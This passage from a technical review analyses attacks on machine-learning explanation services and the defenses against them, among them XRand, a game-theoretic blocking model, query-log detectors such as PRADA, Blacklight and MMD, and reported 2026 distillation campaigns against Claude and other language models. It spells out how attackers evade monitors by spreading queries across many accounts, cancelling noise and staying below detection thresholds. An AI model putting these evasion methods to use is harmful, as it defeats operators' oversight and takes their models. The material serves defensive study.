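Nguyen and colleagues measured explanation quality by erasing the 20% of features that each explanation ranked highest and recording how much the prediction changed. With ε = 1 or 10, XRand's explanations did about as well as the original SHAP values. In one example they gave, fewer than ten of the 2,351 values changed noticeably.

This test would probably miss most of the damage. A fifth of EMBER's features is about 470, while XRand swaps features within the top 60 of the overall ranking. Most swapped features would stay among the 470, so the test would erase nearly the same set with or without XRand. But an analyst who reads only the top few reasons for a "harmless" verdict could see different reasons. The researchers would have to test the few features that people read to find out how much this matters.

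XRand also hides only which of the top 60 features belong in the top ten, not which features make up the 60. An attacker who can alter most of those 60 has little need to know their order. Nguyen and colleagues set k equal to the number of features in the attacker's trigger, a number that a real operator wouldn't know.

*XSub* (Vu, Lai and Nguyen, 2024), which shares two authors with XRand, points out that correlated features may reveal what such a defense hides. In an image, neighboring pixels tend to be important together, so an unaltered pixel can reveal the importance of the one beside it. The paper doesn't test this against XRand. It does test an explanation-guided backdoor on two image datasets, and with 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time on both. But the same kind of alteration had fooled the clean models slightly more often, so the experiment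 doesn't show that the poisoning helped.

XRand also leaves the predictions unchanged. A caller who receives scores can compute SHAP values from them and get a feature ranking without XRand's swaps, as in the attack that succeeded 55% of the time with 17 editable features. An attacker with a substitute model doesn't need to query the service at all. Nguyen and colleagues tested only attackers who relied on the explanations they were given, so the fall from 77.8% to 10.2% doesn't apply to either attacker.

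## Repeated requests as a game between user and operator

XRand falsifies explanations the same way for every user. An operator could instead add more noise for users it suspects and block those it thinks are about to attack. Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues (2024) model this as a game in *Towards a Game-theoretic Understanding of Explanation-based Membership Inference Attacks*. The attacker behaves like an honest user while learning from the explanations, and the operator has to decide when to stop answering without knowing whether the user is honest.

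### The players and their choices

The game has one operator and one user, who is either honest or malicious. The operator doesn't know which, and assigns probability π to the user being honest. A malicious user wants to infer which records were in the training data. Explanations tend to have lower variance for those records, so the user keeps requesting explanations to find a good variance threshold for separating them from other records.

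At every moment, the malicious user chooses between continuing to query and stopping to attack, and the operator chooses between answering and blocking the user for good. Each faces a stopping problem, which is a choice of when to end something. As long as the operator answers, it adds noise to the explanations, and it adds more when π is lower.

Kumari and colleagues assume that the variance v changes over time as a geometric Brownian motion, a process best known as a model of stock prices:

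dv = μv dt + σv dW

Here dW is a random shock, the drift μ is the average growth rate, and the volatility σ sets the size of the random changes. Each change is a percentage of the current value, so v never becomes negative. Most payoffs are proportional to v, because the model assigns more value to explanations with higher variance.

| Event | Malicious user gets | Operator gets, user malicious | Operator gets, user honest |
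|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps querying | Pv | rₑv | rₑv |
| Attack succeeds | (M + d′)v − d | −d′ | – |
| Operator blocks | −k | kv | rₑv |

P is the value of an explanation to the user, and rₑ is the operator's reward for serving someone. M is the value of the information gained, d′ is the benefit of a successful attack, and d is its cost. The reward k for blocking an attacker is larger than rₑ, but blocking has a fixed cost c.

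Each side has a threshold that depends on π. The operator blocks the user when v reaches U(π). The malicious user imitates an honest one while v is below L(π), and may attack once v reaches it. The two thresholds form an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing its own. Economists call this a signaling game because behavior can signal a player's type, and they say honest and malicious users "pool" while they behave alike.

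### A belief that can only rise

After observing the user for a while, the operator updates its belief from π₀ to

π = 1 / (1 + (1 − π₀)R)

where R is a probability that measures how close v has come to the threshold. Kumari and colleagues present this as Bayes' rule, with a likelihood of 1 for an honest user and R for a malicious one. But Bayes' rule with those likelihoods is

π = π₀ / (π₀ + (1 − π₀)R)

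The printed formula has a 1 in both places where π₀ should be. Since (1 − π₀)R is at most 1, the result never falls below one half. It never falls below π₀ either, because even with R = 1 it equals 1/(2 − π₀), which is at least π₀. The operator's trust therefore rises with every update until the user attacks or the operator identifies the user as malicious, when it drops to zero. Ten updates with R = 1 raise trust from 0.2 to 0.91. The correct rule would leave it at 0.2, because both types of user are equally likely to behave this way. An operator using the printed formula would soon send almost clean explanations to everyone.

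It is also unclear what R should measure. Kumari and colleagues cite an earlier version of the economic model in Gryglewicz and Kolb's *Strategic Pricing in Volatile Markets* (2023). In that model, a competitor deciding whether to enter a market doesn't know whether the established firm has high or low costs. A high-cost firm can keep its prices low to look like a low-cost one. R is the probability that a high-cost firm would have revealed its costs by now, so the likelihood that it has not is 1 − R. The table shows the new belief under each rule when π₀ is 0.2.

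| R | Printed formula | Bayes' rule, likelihood R | Bayes' rule, likelihood 1 − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

In the third column, a user who comes close to the threshold looks more suspicious, while in the last column, a user looks more trustworthy if they haven't attacked by the time a malicious user probably would have. The last column fits the equilibrium better, because the malicious user starts attacking with some probability once v reaches L.

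### Whether to block trusted users sooner

In the model, the blocking threshold U never rises with π, the probability that the user is honest, so the operator may block a trusted user at a lower variance than a distrusted one. Kumari and colleagues reason that a user whose variance is close to the threshold is less likely to be honest, but π should already reflect this. The model's first version, in *A Game-theoretic Understanding of Repeated Explanations in ML Models* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2022), describes U as increasing when it sets up the game but as non-increasing in the theorem.

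The payoffs in the table imply that U should rise. Suppose the malicious user imitates an honest one forever, so the operator learns nothing. Blocking gains the operator (k − rₑ)v if the user is malicious and nothing if the user is honest, so the expected gain is (1 − π)(k − rₑ)v. The cost c stays the same. The standard solution to this stopping problem is

U(π) = u / (1 − π)

where u is the threshold for a user known to be malicious. The operator should let v rise to twice u if π is 0.5, and to ten times u if π is 0.9. Gryglewicz and Kolb derive the same factor of 1/(1 − π) for a competitor who expects to learn nothing, and their entry threshold also rises with trust when there is something to learn.

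Kumari and colleagues reach a different answer because they treat the user as certainly malicious in their condition for blocking, whatever π is. In their proof, they also write U as a fraction and wrongly conclude that it can't rise if either the numerator or the denominator falls. Both are negative here, so lowering the numerator raises U. For example, −6/−3 is 2, and −9/−3 is 3.

Trusted users get less noise and so learn more from each explanation, which is a reasonable argument for limiting them more strictly. The payoffs don't include this effect, though, and the operator could avoid the problem by not reducing the noise so much.

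The payoffs also mean that the operator loses nothing by blocking an honest user, since it gets rₑv either way. If blocking an honest user meant losing that income, the gain from blocking would be (1 − π)kv − rₑv, which is positive only if π is below 1 − rₑ/k. The 2022 version's simulation for Integrated Gradients used rₑ = 5 and k = 5.4, so the operator would have to be about 93% sure that a user was malicious before it could gain from blocking. Counting the damage from a successful attack would lower that figure, but false alarms would still lose the operator income.

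### A threshold made of payoffs

Kumari and colleagues set out to prove that there is an optimal variance threshold for identifying members and that an attacker can find it. Their formula for u is

u = β/(β − 1) × c(r − μ)/(k − rₑ)

where r is the rate at which both players discount the future and β is a number above 1 that depends on r, μ and σ. Nothing in the formula compares members with non-members. Doubling the cost c doubles the threshold, even though the model and its training data are the same as before. In the 2022 simulations, k − rₑ was 0.4 for Integrated Gradients and 5 for gradients multiplied by the input, and this choice alone makes the threshold 12.5 times higher for Integrated Gradients. The formula may tell an operator when to block, but it doesn't give an attacker the variance that best separates training records from others.

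The attacker's threshold has a different problem. It has to satisfy

L = λ(L, π) × (r − μ)/P

where λ is the payoff from ending the game. For the simulations in the 2024 paper, Kumari and colleagues assume that

λ(v, π) = v × (0.8 log(2π) + π)/b

with b chosen separately for each explanation method. With this payoff, L appears as a factor on both sides of the equation and cancels, so the equation doesn't determine L. The curves that the paper plots for L presumably come from multiplying the simulated variance by the chosen function of π.

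The existence theorem is also conditional. Kumari and colleagues define an upper bound on L for explanations with the least noise and a lower bound for explanations with the most noise. They prove that the two bounds meet at a unique equilibrium if and only if the payoffs satisfy a certain inequality. Gryglewicz and Kolb prove more about their own game, showing that each side's threshold depends on the other's and that exactly one pair of thresholds of the kind they study is consistent.

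### What the simulations measured

Kumari and colleagues ran the game for neural networks trained on Purchase, Texas, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Adult Income. The explanations were gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For each combination, they computed the explanation variances of the test records, used these to set μ and σ, and simulated 100 further values of v, without simulating an attacker's choice of queries. They then used u as the membership threshold and counted how many training records had a variance below it.

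With gradients multiplied by the input, the attack identified more than half of the training records on every dataset except CIFAR-10. With the other three explanation methods, it identified all the training records on Purchase and Texas but less than half on CIFAR-10. Of these three, only LRP let it identify more than 50% on Adult Income. For CIFAR-10, the bounds on L never met, so the game had no equilibrium. Kumari and colleagues attribute this to large fluctuations in the variance.

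These percentages are weak evidence of how well the attack works, because the tests included no non-members and so couldn't measure false positives. A threshold higher than every variance would also identify 100% of the training records, but it would label every non-member as a member too. Without a false-positive rate, a result below 50% isn't necessarily a failure either.

The other experiments have the same limitation:

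- **Model size.** On synthetic data with two classes, a small network gave results like those on the real datasets. With 100 classes, the operator's belief stayed at 1 and it added no noise. Kumari and colleagues blame underfitting. The network's loss was about 5.74, worse than the 4.6 it would get by giving every class the same probability.
- **Input dimension.** With a larger network and two classes, the attack found more than half of the members at 1,000 features, but less than half at 100 or 6,000. At 10 features the simulated variance fell to zero, so there was no game to analyze. With 100 classes there was no equilibrium at any dimension, and the researchers used the last simulated variance as the threshold.
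- **Training length.** When they varied training between 30 and 60 passes over the data, longer training increased the share of members found on Adult Income, made no difference on Texas and reduced it on Purchase. They conclude that overfitting doesn't always help the attacker. But retraining can also move the threshold, so a lower share doesn't show that members had become harder to tell from non-members.

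The 2022 version measured the explanation's relevance instead of its variance and took its data from 500 flower images. The operator blocked the attacker in time with three explanation methods but not with gradients multiplied by the input. However, the researchers had also given the attacker the lowest cost and the highest benefit in that case, so the result may not be due to the explanation method.

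### Whether explanation variance behaves like a stock price

Consecutive requests for explanations may be unrelated, whereas tomorrow's stock price starts from today's. In the credit example, the gradient has a variance of about 0.021 for the refused applicant but only 0.00004 for an applicant with a 0.99 probability of approval. An honest loan officer who submits both applications in a row changes the variance by a factor of more than 500 in a single step. A geometric Brownian motion cannot represent such a jump, which could cross both thresholds at once.

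The example also shows a problem with using high variance as a warning sign. Applicants close to the decision boundary produce high variances, and they may benefit most from an explanation. An operator following the model could therefore block honest borderline applicants and keep answering requests about training records, whose variances tend to be low.

Test records can't supply a realistic drift, because they aren't a sequence of requests from any user. The 2022 version reports simulating from the estimated mean and standard deviation of the explanation values, but drift is a growth rate, which the mean doesn't measure. For example, doubling every explanation value would quadruple the mean variance without changing how fast the variance grows. The 2024 paper computes μ and σ from the variances of the test records but gives no further detail, so it may have the same flaw.

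v can fall on most paths even when its drift μ is positive, although Kumari and colleagues expect it to rise. The average over many paths grows at rate μ, but the median grows at μ − σ²/2. If μ is 0.02 and σ is 0.3, then after 100 steps the average is 7.4 times the starting value, while the median is 8% of it. This probably explains why the variance collapsed in the test with 10 features, where σ was above 1.

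Kumari and colleagues assume that the best attacker would choose queries whose variances follow this process, but they don't say how to find such queries. Known attacks work differently. XposedMIA needs only one request per target after calibration, and the likelihood-ratio attacks in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* have no single threshold to search for.

*Bayesian Signaling and Entry Decisions under Uncertain Market Conditions*, a later paper on market entry by Issah and Pramanik, uses a more flexible process in which demand returns toward a normal level and its volatility depends on its current value. This might suit a user whose requests have a variance that fluctuates around a typical level, but it still assumes that each value depends on the one before. An operator would have to check these processes against real query logs to know whether any of them fits.

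### What good behavior tells the operator

The game's central idea doesn't depend on the variance or the faulty formula. If a malicious user always imitates an honest one, honest behavior is no evidence of honesty. An operator whose belief starts at 0.8 should still have the same belief after a thousand ordinary requests.

In the model in *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes* (Gryglewicz and Kolb, 2022), a person gains trust only by continuing to behave well when a dishonest person would have been tempted to stop. If an operator believes with probability 0.8 that a user is honest and has seen no attack, that probability should rise to just 0.82 if a malicious user would have had a 10% chance of attacking by now. If the chance was 90%, it should rise to 0.98. An operator who rewards old accounts or long records of harmless requests with clearer explanations makes those explanations easy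 for attackers to get.

Both sides still have to decide when to stop. Suppose a successful attack would cost the operator $10,000 and blocking an honest customer would cost $100. If a malicious user has a 1% chance of succeeding before the next review, the operator should block anyone whose π, the probability that the user is honest, is below 0.5. If the chance is 10%, the threshold rises to 0.91. For attacks that need many explanations, the operator could judge how close the user is to success by counting the explanations already released to them, which is a more direct measure than the explanations' variance.

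The threat of blocking also gives the attacker less reason to be patient. If every request carries a 10% risk of being blocked, the attacker has a 12% chance of completing 20 more. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) analyzes a general game in which one player builds a reputation and the other can leave. It finds that even a very patient player can lose the incentive to build a reputation for fear that the other will leave. An operator who blocks people quickly might therefore face attackers who spend less time pretending to be honest and strike earlier, with less information.

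### An attacker with many accounts

In the game, blocking the user ends the attack, but a real attacker can open another account and keep everything they have learned. If an attack needs 1,000 explanations and the operator starts to worry after 50, the attacker can spread the requests over 20 accounts. Each account starts with the trust the operator gives any new customer, and none has to show unusual activity.

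An attacker with several accounts can also reduce or remove the noise. If the operator draws new noise for every answer, an attacker who requests the same explanation from 100 equally trusted accounts and averages the answers cuts the typical error to a tenth. The operator can prevent this by always using the same noise for the same record. But if it scales that noise according to trust, an attacker who knows the scaling can combine answers from accounts with different trust levels to cancel the noise. Suppose a feature's true score is 0.40, and the service adds 0.10 for a suspected user and 0.05 for a trusted one. The accounts receive 0.50 and 0.45. An attacker who knows that the trusted account gets half the noise can calculate 2 × 0.45 − 0.50 = 0.40, the exact score.

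The operator could draw separate noise for each level of trust, which would leave the attacker only a few different answers to average. Limiting the total number of explanations is harder, because π would have to describe the person behind the accounts instead of each account. Identity checks and fees make new accounts more expensive, but an attacker who can afford them will still look like unrelated customers unless the operator finds a connection between the accounts' queries.

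## Detecting probing in the query log

An operator who wants to connect such accounts can start with the query log, which records who sent each input, when, and whether they asked for an explanation. Most attacks leave some pattern in the log, but honest users leave similar ones. An attacker who receives explanations also needs fewer requests, so there is less of a pattern to find.

### Signs of an attack

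The main detection studies all used services that return only predictions or text. The table's matches between signs and explanation attacks are therefore inferences from how the attacks work.

| Sign | Attacks likely to leave it | Honest users who also leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Many requests | Data-free extraction, label-only evasion | Large business customers |
| Near-duplicate inputs | Evasion, AUTOLYCUS, membership tests that remove parts of an image | Cameras sending successive video frames |
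| Inputs along a line | Binary search for a network's hidden units, Cutpurse | Analysts varying one feature to see its effect |
| Inputs close to the decision boundary | DualCF, label-only evasion | Borderline applicants |
| A high share of requests for explanations | Any attack that relies on the explanation endpoint | Auditors, lenders who must give reasons |

Line searches may be the easiest to recognize because their queries all lie on one straight line, which would never happen with ordinary photographs. With the range and resolution given earlier, copying a two-layer network with 100 hidden units takes roughly 33 halvings of the range per unit, or about 3,300 gradient requests along the line.

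Closeness to the boundary is harder to interpret. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a monitor that flags an account when the model gives its two most likely classes nearly equal probabilities on many of the account's queries. This should catch DualCF, which sends every counterfactual back to the service. But explanations can also lead ordinary users to send queries on the boundary. For example, a refused applicant who learns that an income of 65 would be enough may apply again with that income.

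The settings of a request can be better evidence of probing than the number of requests. For example, few honest users would have a reason to set an Integrated Gradients baseline almost identical to the input.

Other attacks leave almost no trace in the query log. XposedMIA sends one request per target after calibration. Aïvodji and colleagues copy models with realistic records that don't depend on earlier answers, so the attacker could send them all in one batch. With 100 records, their surrogates reached about 89% fidelity on Adult Income and 97% on Default Credit. Aïvodji and colleagues expect monitors to find it very hard to tell so few ordinary-looking queries from legitimate ones.

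Operators should also watch the prediction endpoint, because an attacker can compute LIME explanations from predictions by sending many altered copies of one input, without requesting an explanation. The attacker's requests won't include explanations computed on a surrogate model or read in a stolen report.

### Testing one account at a time

*PRADA* (2018) looks for unnatural distances between one client's inputs. For each new input, it measures the distance to the closest earlier input from that client that the model put in the same class. To save memory, it compares new inputs only with earlier ones that were far enough apart. In ordinary use, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve, while an attacker who generates inputs by a rule tends to produce the same few distances repeatedly.

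Suppose an attacker looks for the single-rule lender's threshold by trying incomes of 0, 64, 32, 48, 40, 44 and 42. Ignoring the split by class, the distances from the third and later incomes to the closest earlier income are 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2. Repeated searches of this kind would give many small distances and a few large ones, a distribution very different from a bell curve.

PRADA waits until it has more than 100 distances, discards extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

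W = (Σᵢ aᵢd₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here d₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in increasing order, d̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ are derived from the values expected at each rank in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances are approximately normally distributed. PRADA raises an alarm when W drops below a threshold δ.

On an MNIST classifier, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms. Both attackers began with 100 natural images, so the alarm came 20 to 40 queries after they switched to generated ones. A third attacker sent 5,000 random images before starting a line search, and PRADA detected that attack after 5,560 queries.

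A traffic-sign classifier was harder to protect. PRADA missed one of four attacks when δ was low enough to avoid all false alarms. A higher δ caught all four but raised many false alarms for honest sequences of photographs taken from a car approaching a sign.

PRADA's reported false-positive rates also understate an honest client's chance of triggering a false alarm, because they are measured per block of 50 queries. At an intermediate setting for traffic signs, the rate was 0.6%. An honest client who makes 6,000 queries fills 120 blocks, and if the blocks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.994¹²⁰, or 51%.

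Explanation attacks can finish before PRADA runs its first test. Gradient matching on MNIST needed only 10 queries, and the counterfactual attack above needed 100. PRADA also has trouble detecting attackers who use natural images. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated an attacker who queries one image classifier with pictures from another dataset, and found that the distances looked much like those of honest users. It concludes that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting this attack or data-free extraction, which includes MEGEX.

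Other per-account monitors use a broader description of a user's queries instead of distance. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to summarize the distribution of a user's queries. Their monitor raised alarms for three types of attack samples and also detected attackers who knew about it. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues that estimates how much information a user has gained and how much of the input space their queries cover. Coverage might reveal the exact attack on decision trees, which has to visit every region of the input space, but this too is an inference.

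### Remembering past inputs

A memory-based detector stores a compact version of each input and checks whether new inputs resemble it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed one to detect evasion attacks in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A neural network converts each image into 256 numbers, which are similar for a photograph and a slightly rotated copy. The detector averages the distances from a new image to the 50 most similar earlier images from the same account, and flags the account if the average falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order.

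In tests, two label-only evasion attacks each triggered the detector about once every 51 queries. One used an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections, and the other used 14,720 queries and triggered 288. The detector can hardly fire more often, because it needs 50 earlier images and clears the account's memory after each detection. If the operator cancels an account at each detection, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial example.

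Explanations might weaken this defense by reducing the number of queries an attacker needs, because an attacker who needs fewer than 51 never triggers it. Chen and colleagues tested services that return only labels, and they had some evidence that services returning scores would be harder to protect. A service that returns gradients would presumably be even harder to protect.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each input with those from all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, slides a short window along the image, and turns the contents of each window into a hash, a scrambled code that is the same only if the contents are the same. It keeps 50 hashes per image. Small changes to a photograph leave most of the hashes intact, so Blacklight flags a new image if more than 25 of its hashes match those of one earlier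 image.

In tests on four image datasets, Blacklight detected every run of five evasion attacks, usually after two to seven queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. When it refused to answer the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. The detector by Chen and colleagues flags only about one query in 50, and on CIFAR-10, attackers who kept going with new accounts still succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time.

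Li and colleagues also simulated an attacker who learns the exact gradient from each query. This is the detection test closest to an endpoint that returns gradient maps. With one standard way of following the gradient, the attack took 6.3 queries on average and Blacklight detected every run. With another, it took 3.1 queries and Blacklight detected 81% of runs. Real saliency maps are less exact, so an attacker using them would probably need more queries and be easier to detect. But the simulation shows that accurate explanations can shorten an attack enough that even a fast detector misses some runs.

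These detectors are reliable only if honest users rarely send nearly identical inputs. That assumption is reasonable for varied photographs, but less so for loan applications. Two unrelated applicants may well have the same debt and number of missed payments, with incomes only $1,000 apart. AUTOLYCUS produces pairs like this, so a detector sensitive enough to catch it could also flag many real applicants.

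Security cameras cause the same problem for image services. Lee and colleagues try to solve it with a second test. Once their system finds a group of similar images, it checks whether the model's scores for them are related over time. Attacks produce related scores because the attacker chooses each query in response to the last answer. The system found every attack in mixed sequences of queries and wrongly flagged at most 6% of honest sequences, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

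The second test assumes that the scores for honest video frames vary independently. This seems doubtful for a camera that follows a person across a room, because each frame depends on the previous one. Lee and colleagues also found that Blacklight can give different hashes to images that are similar by the measure it is meant to approximate, so its detection rates may not hold against an attacker who studies it.

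### Comparing whole windows of traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare recent traffic with past honest traffic, without needing to know which account sent what. Their detector is for language-model services. It converts each query into a vector, so that queries about similar subjects get similar vectors, and then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

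MMD² = mean of k(x, x′) + mean of k(y, y′) − 2 × mean of k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different queries from the new window, y and y′ are different queries from past traffic, and k is near 1 for similar queries and near 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose half of a service's past queries were about homework and half about cooking, and let k be 1 for two queries on the same subject and 0 otherwise. If an attacker sends every query in a window, all about homework, the discrepancy is 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the attacker sends only a tenth of the window and honest users send the rest, homework makes up 55% of the queries and the discrepancy is 0.505 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.005. This is a hundredth of the earlier value because the discrepancy is, in general, proportional to the square of the attacker's share.

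Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic, in windows of 1,500 queries. They set the threshold using only honest traffic. The table shows the percentage of windows flagged and includes, for comparison, a version of PRADA adapted to text.

| Attacker's share of the window | MMD | PRADA, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| 5% | 59.0 | 18.9 |
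| 10% | 93.7 | 25.4 |
| 25% | 100 | 58.2 |
| All | 100 | 77.8 |

The legitimate traffic in many of these tests came from a single kind of text, such as film reviews, so it was much more uniform than the traffic of a public service. When another researcher ran an MMD test of this kind on real chat traffic, the false-alarm rate was 11.6%, although the test was set for 1%.

An operator could apply the formula to images or loan applications by changing how it measures similarity. The operator might then detect an evasion attack that fills a window with copies of one picture. It would not detect a counterfactual attack whose records come from the same population as the honest applicants, because both sets of records would have the same distribution.

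### Seventeen weeks of chat traffic

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses real chat traffic to test whether an operator can recognize a group of accounts that are jointly copying a model when payment details, addresses and devices don't connect them. It uses English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and treats each scrambled internet address as one account.

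Khilar developed the monitor on 56 weeks of conversations, then froze it and ran it once on 17 later weeks not used in its design. In each test, a simulated attacker's 50 accounts replaced honest ones. The attacker's accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week in total, and each sent about as many as a typical account, so none stood out by volume.

The monitor summarizes how each account's topics differ from the traffic of the previous four weeks. It then looks for the group of accounts whose differences are most alike and compares that group's score with the scores of the most coordinated groups in past weeks. The first version of the monitor, the two-scale test, can single out one honest user with an unusual hobby, because accounts with large differences dominate the search. The second, hollowed selection, compares only the direction of the differences, so it treats accounts with differences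 of (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) as a perfect match even though the second account's difference is ten times smaller. The third, multi-outlier selection, checks several candidate groups and keeps the highest score.

The table shows the percentage of tests on the 17 weeks in which each version raised an alarm.

| What the accounts were doing | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying with a mathematics dataset | 86 | 100 | 97 |
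| The same, half hidden among ordinary queries | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Copying with queries chosen to resemble users' | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Honest evaluation from 10 accounts | 87 | 100 | 97 |
| Honest evaluation from 3 accounts | 88 | 34 | 93 |
| Ordinary use (false alarms) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Per-account monitors caught 1% or less of the same kind of mathematics campaign, although Khilar tested them only on the development weeks. The comparison clearly favors looking at accounts together. In the development weeks, almost all the accounts that the two-scale test flagged belonged to the attacker, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts. An alarm therefore gives investigators a place to start, but they have to find most of the attacker's accounts themselves.

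The rows for honest evaluation show false alarms. A company that wants to measure a model's ability in mathematics might send it a standard set of test questions from several accounts. Ten accounts doing this triggered every version of the monitor as often as copying did, because the monitor detects groups that share an unusual topic, whatever their reason for sharing it.

Khilar shows that better statistics cannot solve this when honest groups behave exactly like attackers. Suppose such a group appears in a fraction π of ordinary weeks, and a test detects its pattern with probability p. The test then raises false alarms in at least πp of ordinary weeks. If the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of α, then

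p ≤ α/π

With α = 1% and an honest evaluation every tenth week, no test can detect the matching attack more than 10% of the time. To detect it more often, the operator would need other information, such as a record of evaluations that customers register in advance.

### Larger services and smaller attacks

The attacker's 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts, depending on the test. When Khilar reduced the attacker's share to 2.5% or less, no version of the monitor combined an acceptable false-alarm rate with useful detection. In larger populations that Khilar assembled from different weeks, the attacker's group still scored above the threshold, but the two-scale test selected the wrong group to score, so a better search method might help. For now, a service with 100,000 accounts can't rely on finding 50 that work together.

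If an attacker was already active during the weeks used to set the monitor's thresholds, the monitor learns to treat the attack as normal. In one test of this, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar advises operators to keep frozen copies of old calibration data alongside the current data and to watch for thresholds that drift.

Hiding made the campaigns less useful to the attacker. Khilar trained a small language model on the answers that each campaign would have collected and tested it on school mathematics. The best campaign that escaped every version of the detector improved the model's score by 4.4 points, compared with 10.4 for an easily detected one. But the experiment used one small model, trained mostly on answers from existing datasets, and the gains from hidden campaigns amounted to between 4 and 18 of 400 test problems.

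These results are weak evidence of how well an operator could protect an explanation endpoint. Copying a language model takes thousands of queries, while the counterfactual attack by Aïvodji and colleagues reached 90% fidelity or more on most of its targets with 250. An attacker who spread those 250 queries evenly over 50 accounts would send only five from each, and Khilar's monitor ignores accounts with fewer than 10 queries a week.

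### Copying campaigns reported in 2026

Attackers' use of many accounts is well documented for language models. They use the accounts for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as widely used and generally legitimate, but accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using it illicitly on Claude models. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account.

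Khilar cites two later cases from an Anthropic report of September 2026. In the larger one, more than 3,500 accounts made over 151 million exchanges in three months, or almost 500 per account per day. Anthropic could link these accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt. In the other, 5,380 accounts forwarded almost 300,000 requests from real customers in ten days, about six per account per day. A volume limit would catch the first campaign, but the second might look exactly like ordinary use because ordinary people wrote the requests. Khilar did not simulate this kind of forwarding and considers doing so the most important remaining experiment.

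Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, according to Khilar. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect model outputs, according to the online law and policy journal Just Security. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory about what they called industrial-scale distillation by companies based in China. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic accused. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies say that the six companies obtained billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

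At least one campaign reportedly sought written reasoning, the closest thing to an explanation that these services return. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* summarizes Anthropic's findings and attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, about 1% of the total. These exchanges targeted reasoning and chain-of-thought data, meaning answers with the intermediate steps written out. The other two companies mainly targeted coding and the use of software tools.

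An attacker can get written steps either from reasoning that the service displays or by asking for them in the prompt, so this description doesn't establish that DeepSeek copied displayed reasoning. An operator can hide displayed reasoning but can hardly stop users from asking for steps. Unlike a saliency map, written reasoning is text that the model generates, and it need not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. The campaigns are good evidence that attackers will open thousands of accounts, but they aren't evidence about attacks on gradients or counterfactuals.

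### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 50 of a service's 100,000 accounts are probing it, and a per-account monitor detects 90% of probers with a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor would flag 45 probers and about 1,000 honest users, so about 4% of the flagged accounts would be probers. For half of the flagged accounts to be probers, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.045%.

Combining signs can help a great deal if they are independent. In that case, an operator who acts only when two such monitors flag the same user would act against about 40 probers and 10 honest users. In practice the signs are not independent. An honest company evaluating a model may send many similar requests, test inputs close to the boundary and ask for an explanation every time, which would set off several monitors at once.

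Running the monitor every week makes the problem worse. If honest accounts triggered it at random, almost 10% would do so at least once in ten weeks. In practice, the same accounts would probably keep triggering it, so fewer accounts would be flagged overall, but certain customers would always be under suspicion.

Khilar's false-alarm rates are per week of traffic instead of per account. A rate of 1.8% therefore means about one false alarm a year for the whole service, and each alarm flags a group of accounts. Over 16 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.982¹⁶, or 25%, which matches what Khilar observed. An operator could easily investigate that many alarms, but if 50 of a service's 100,000 accounts are probers, their share is 0.05%, far below the 2.5% at which the monitor stopped working.

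### Responding to an alarm

With so many false alarms, the best response depends mostly on what it costs honest users.

| Response | Effect on a prober | Effect on an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | None until the reviewer decides | Someone reads their queries |
| Slower service | Delays attacks that need many requests | Waits longer for answers |
| Coarser explanations | Learns less from each request | Gets less helpful reasons |
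| Refusing similar queries | Stops a search around one input | Loses some answers |
| Blocking the account | Has to open another | Loses the service |

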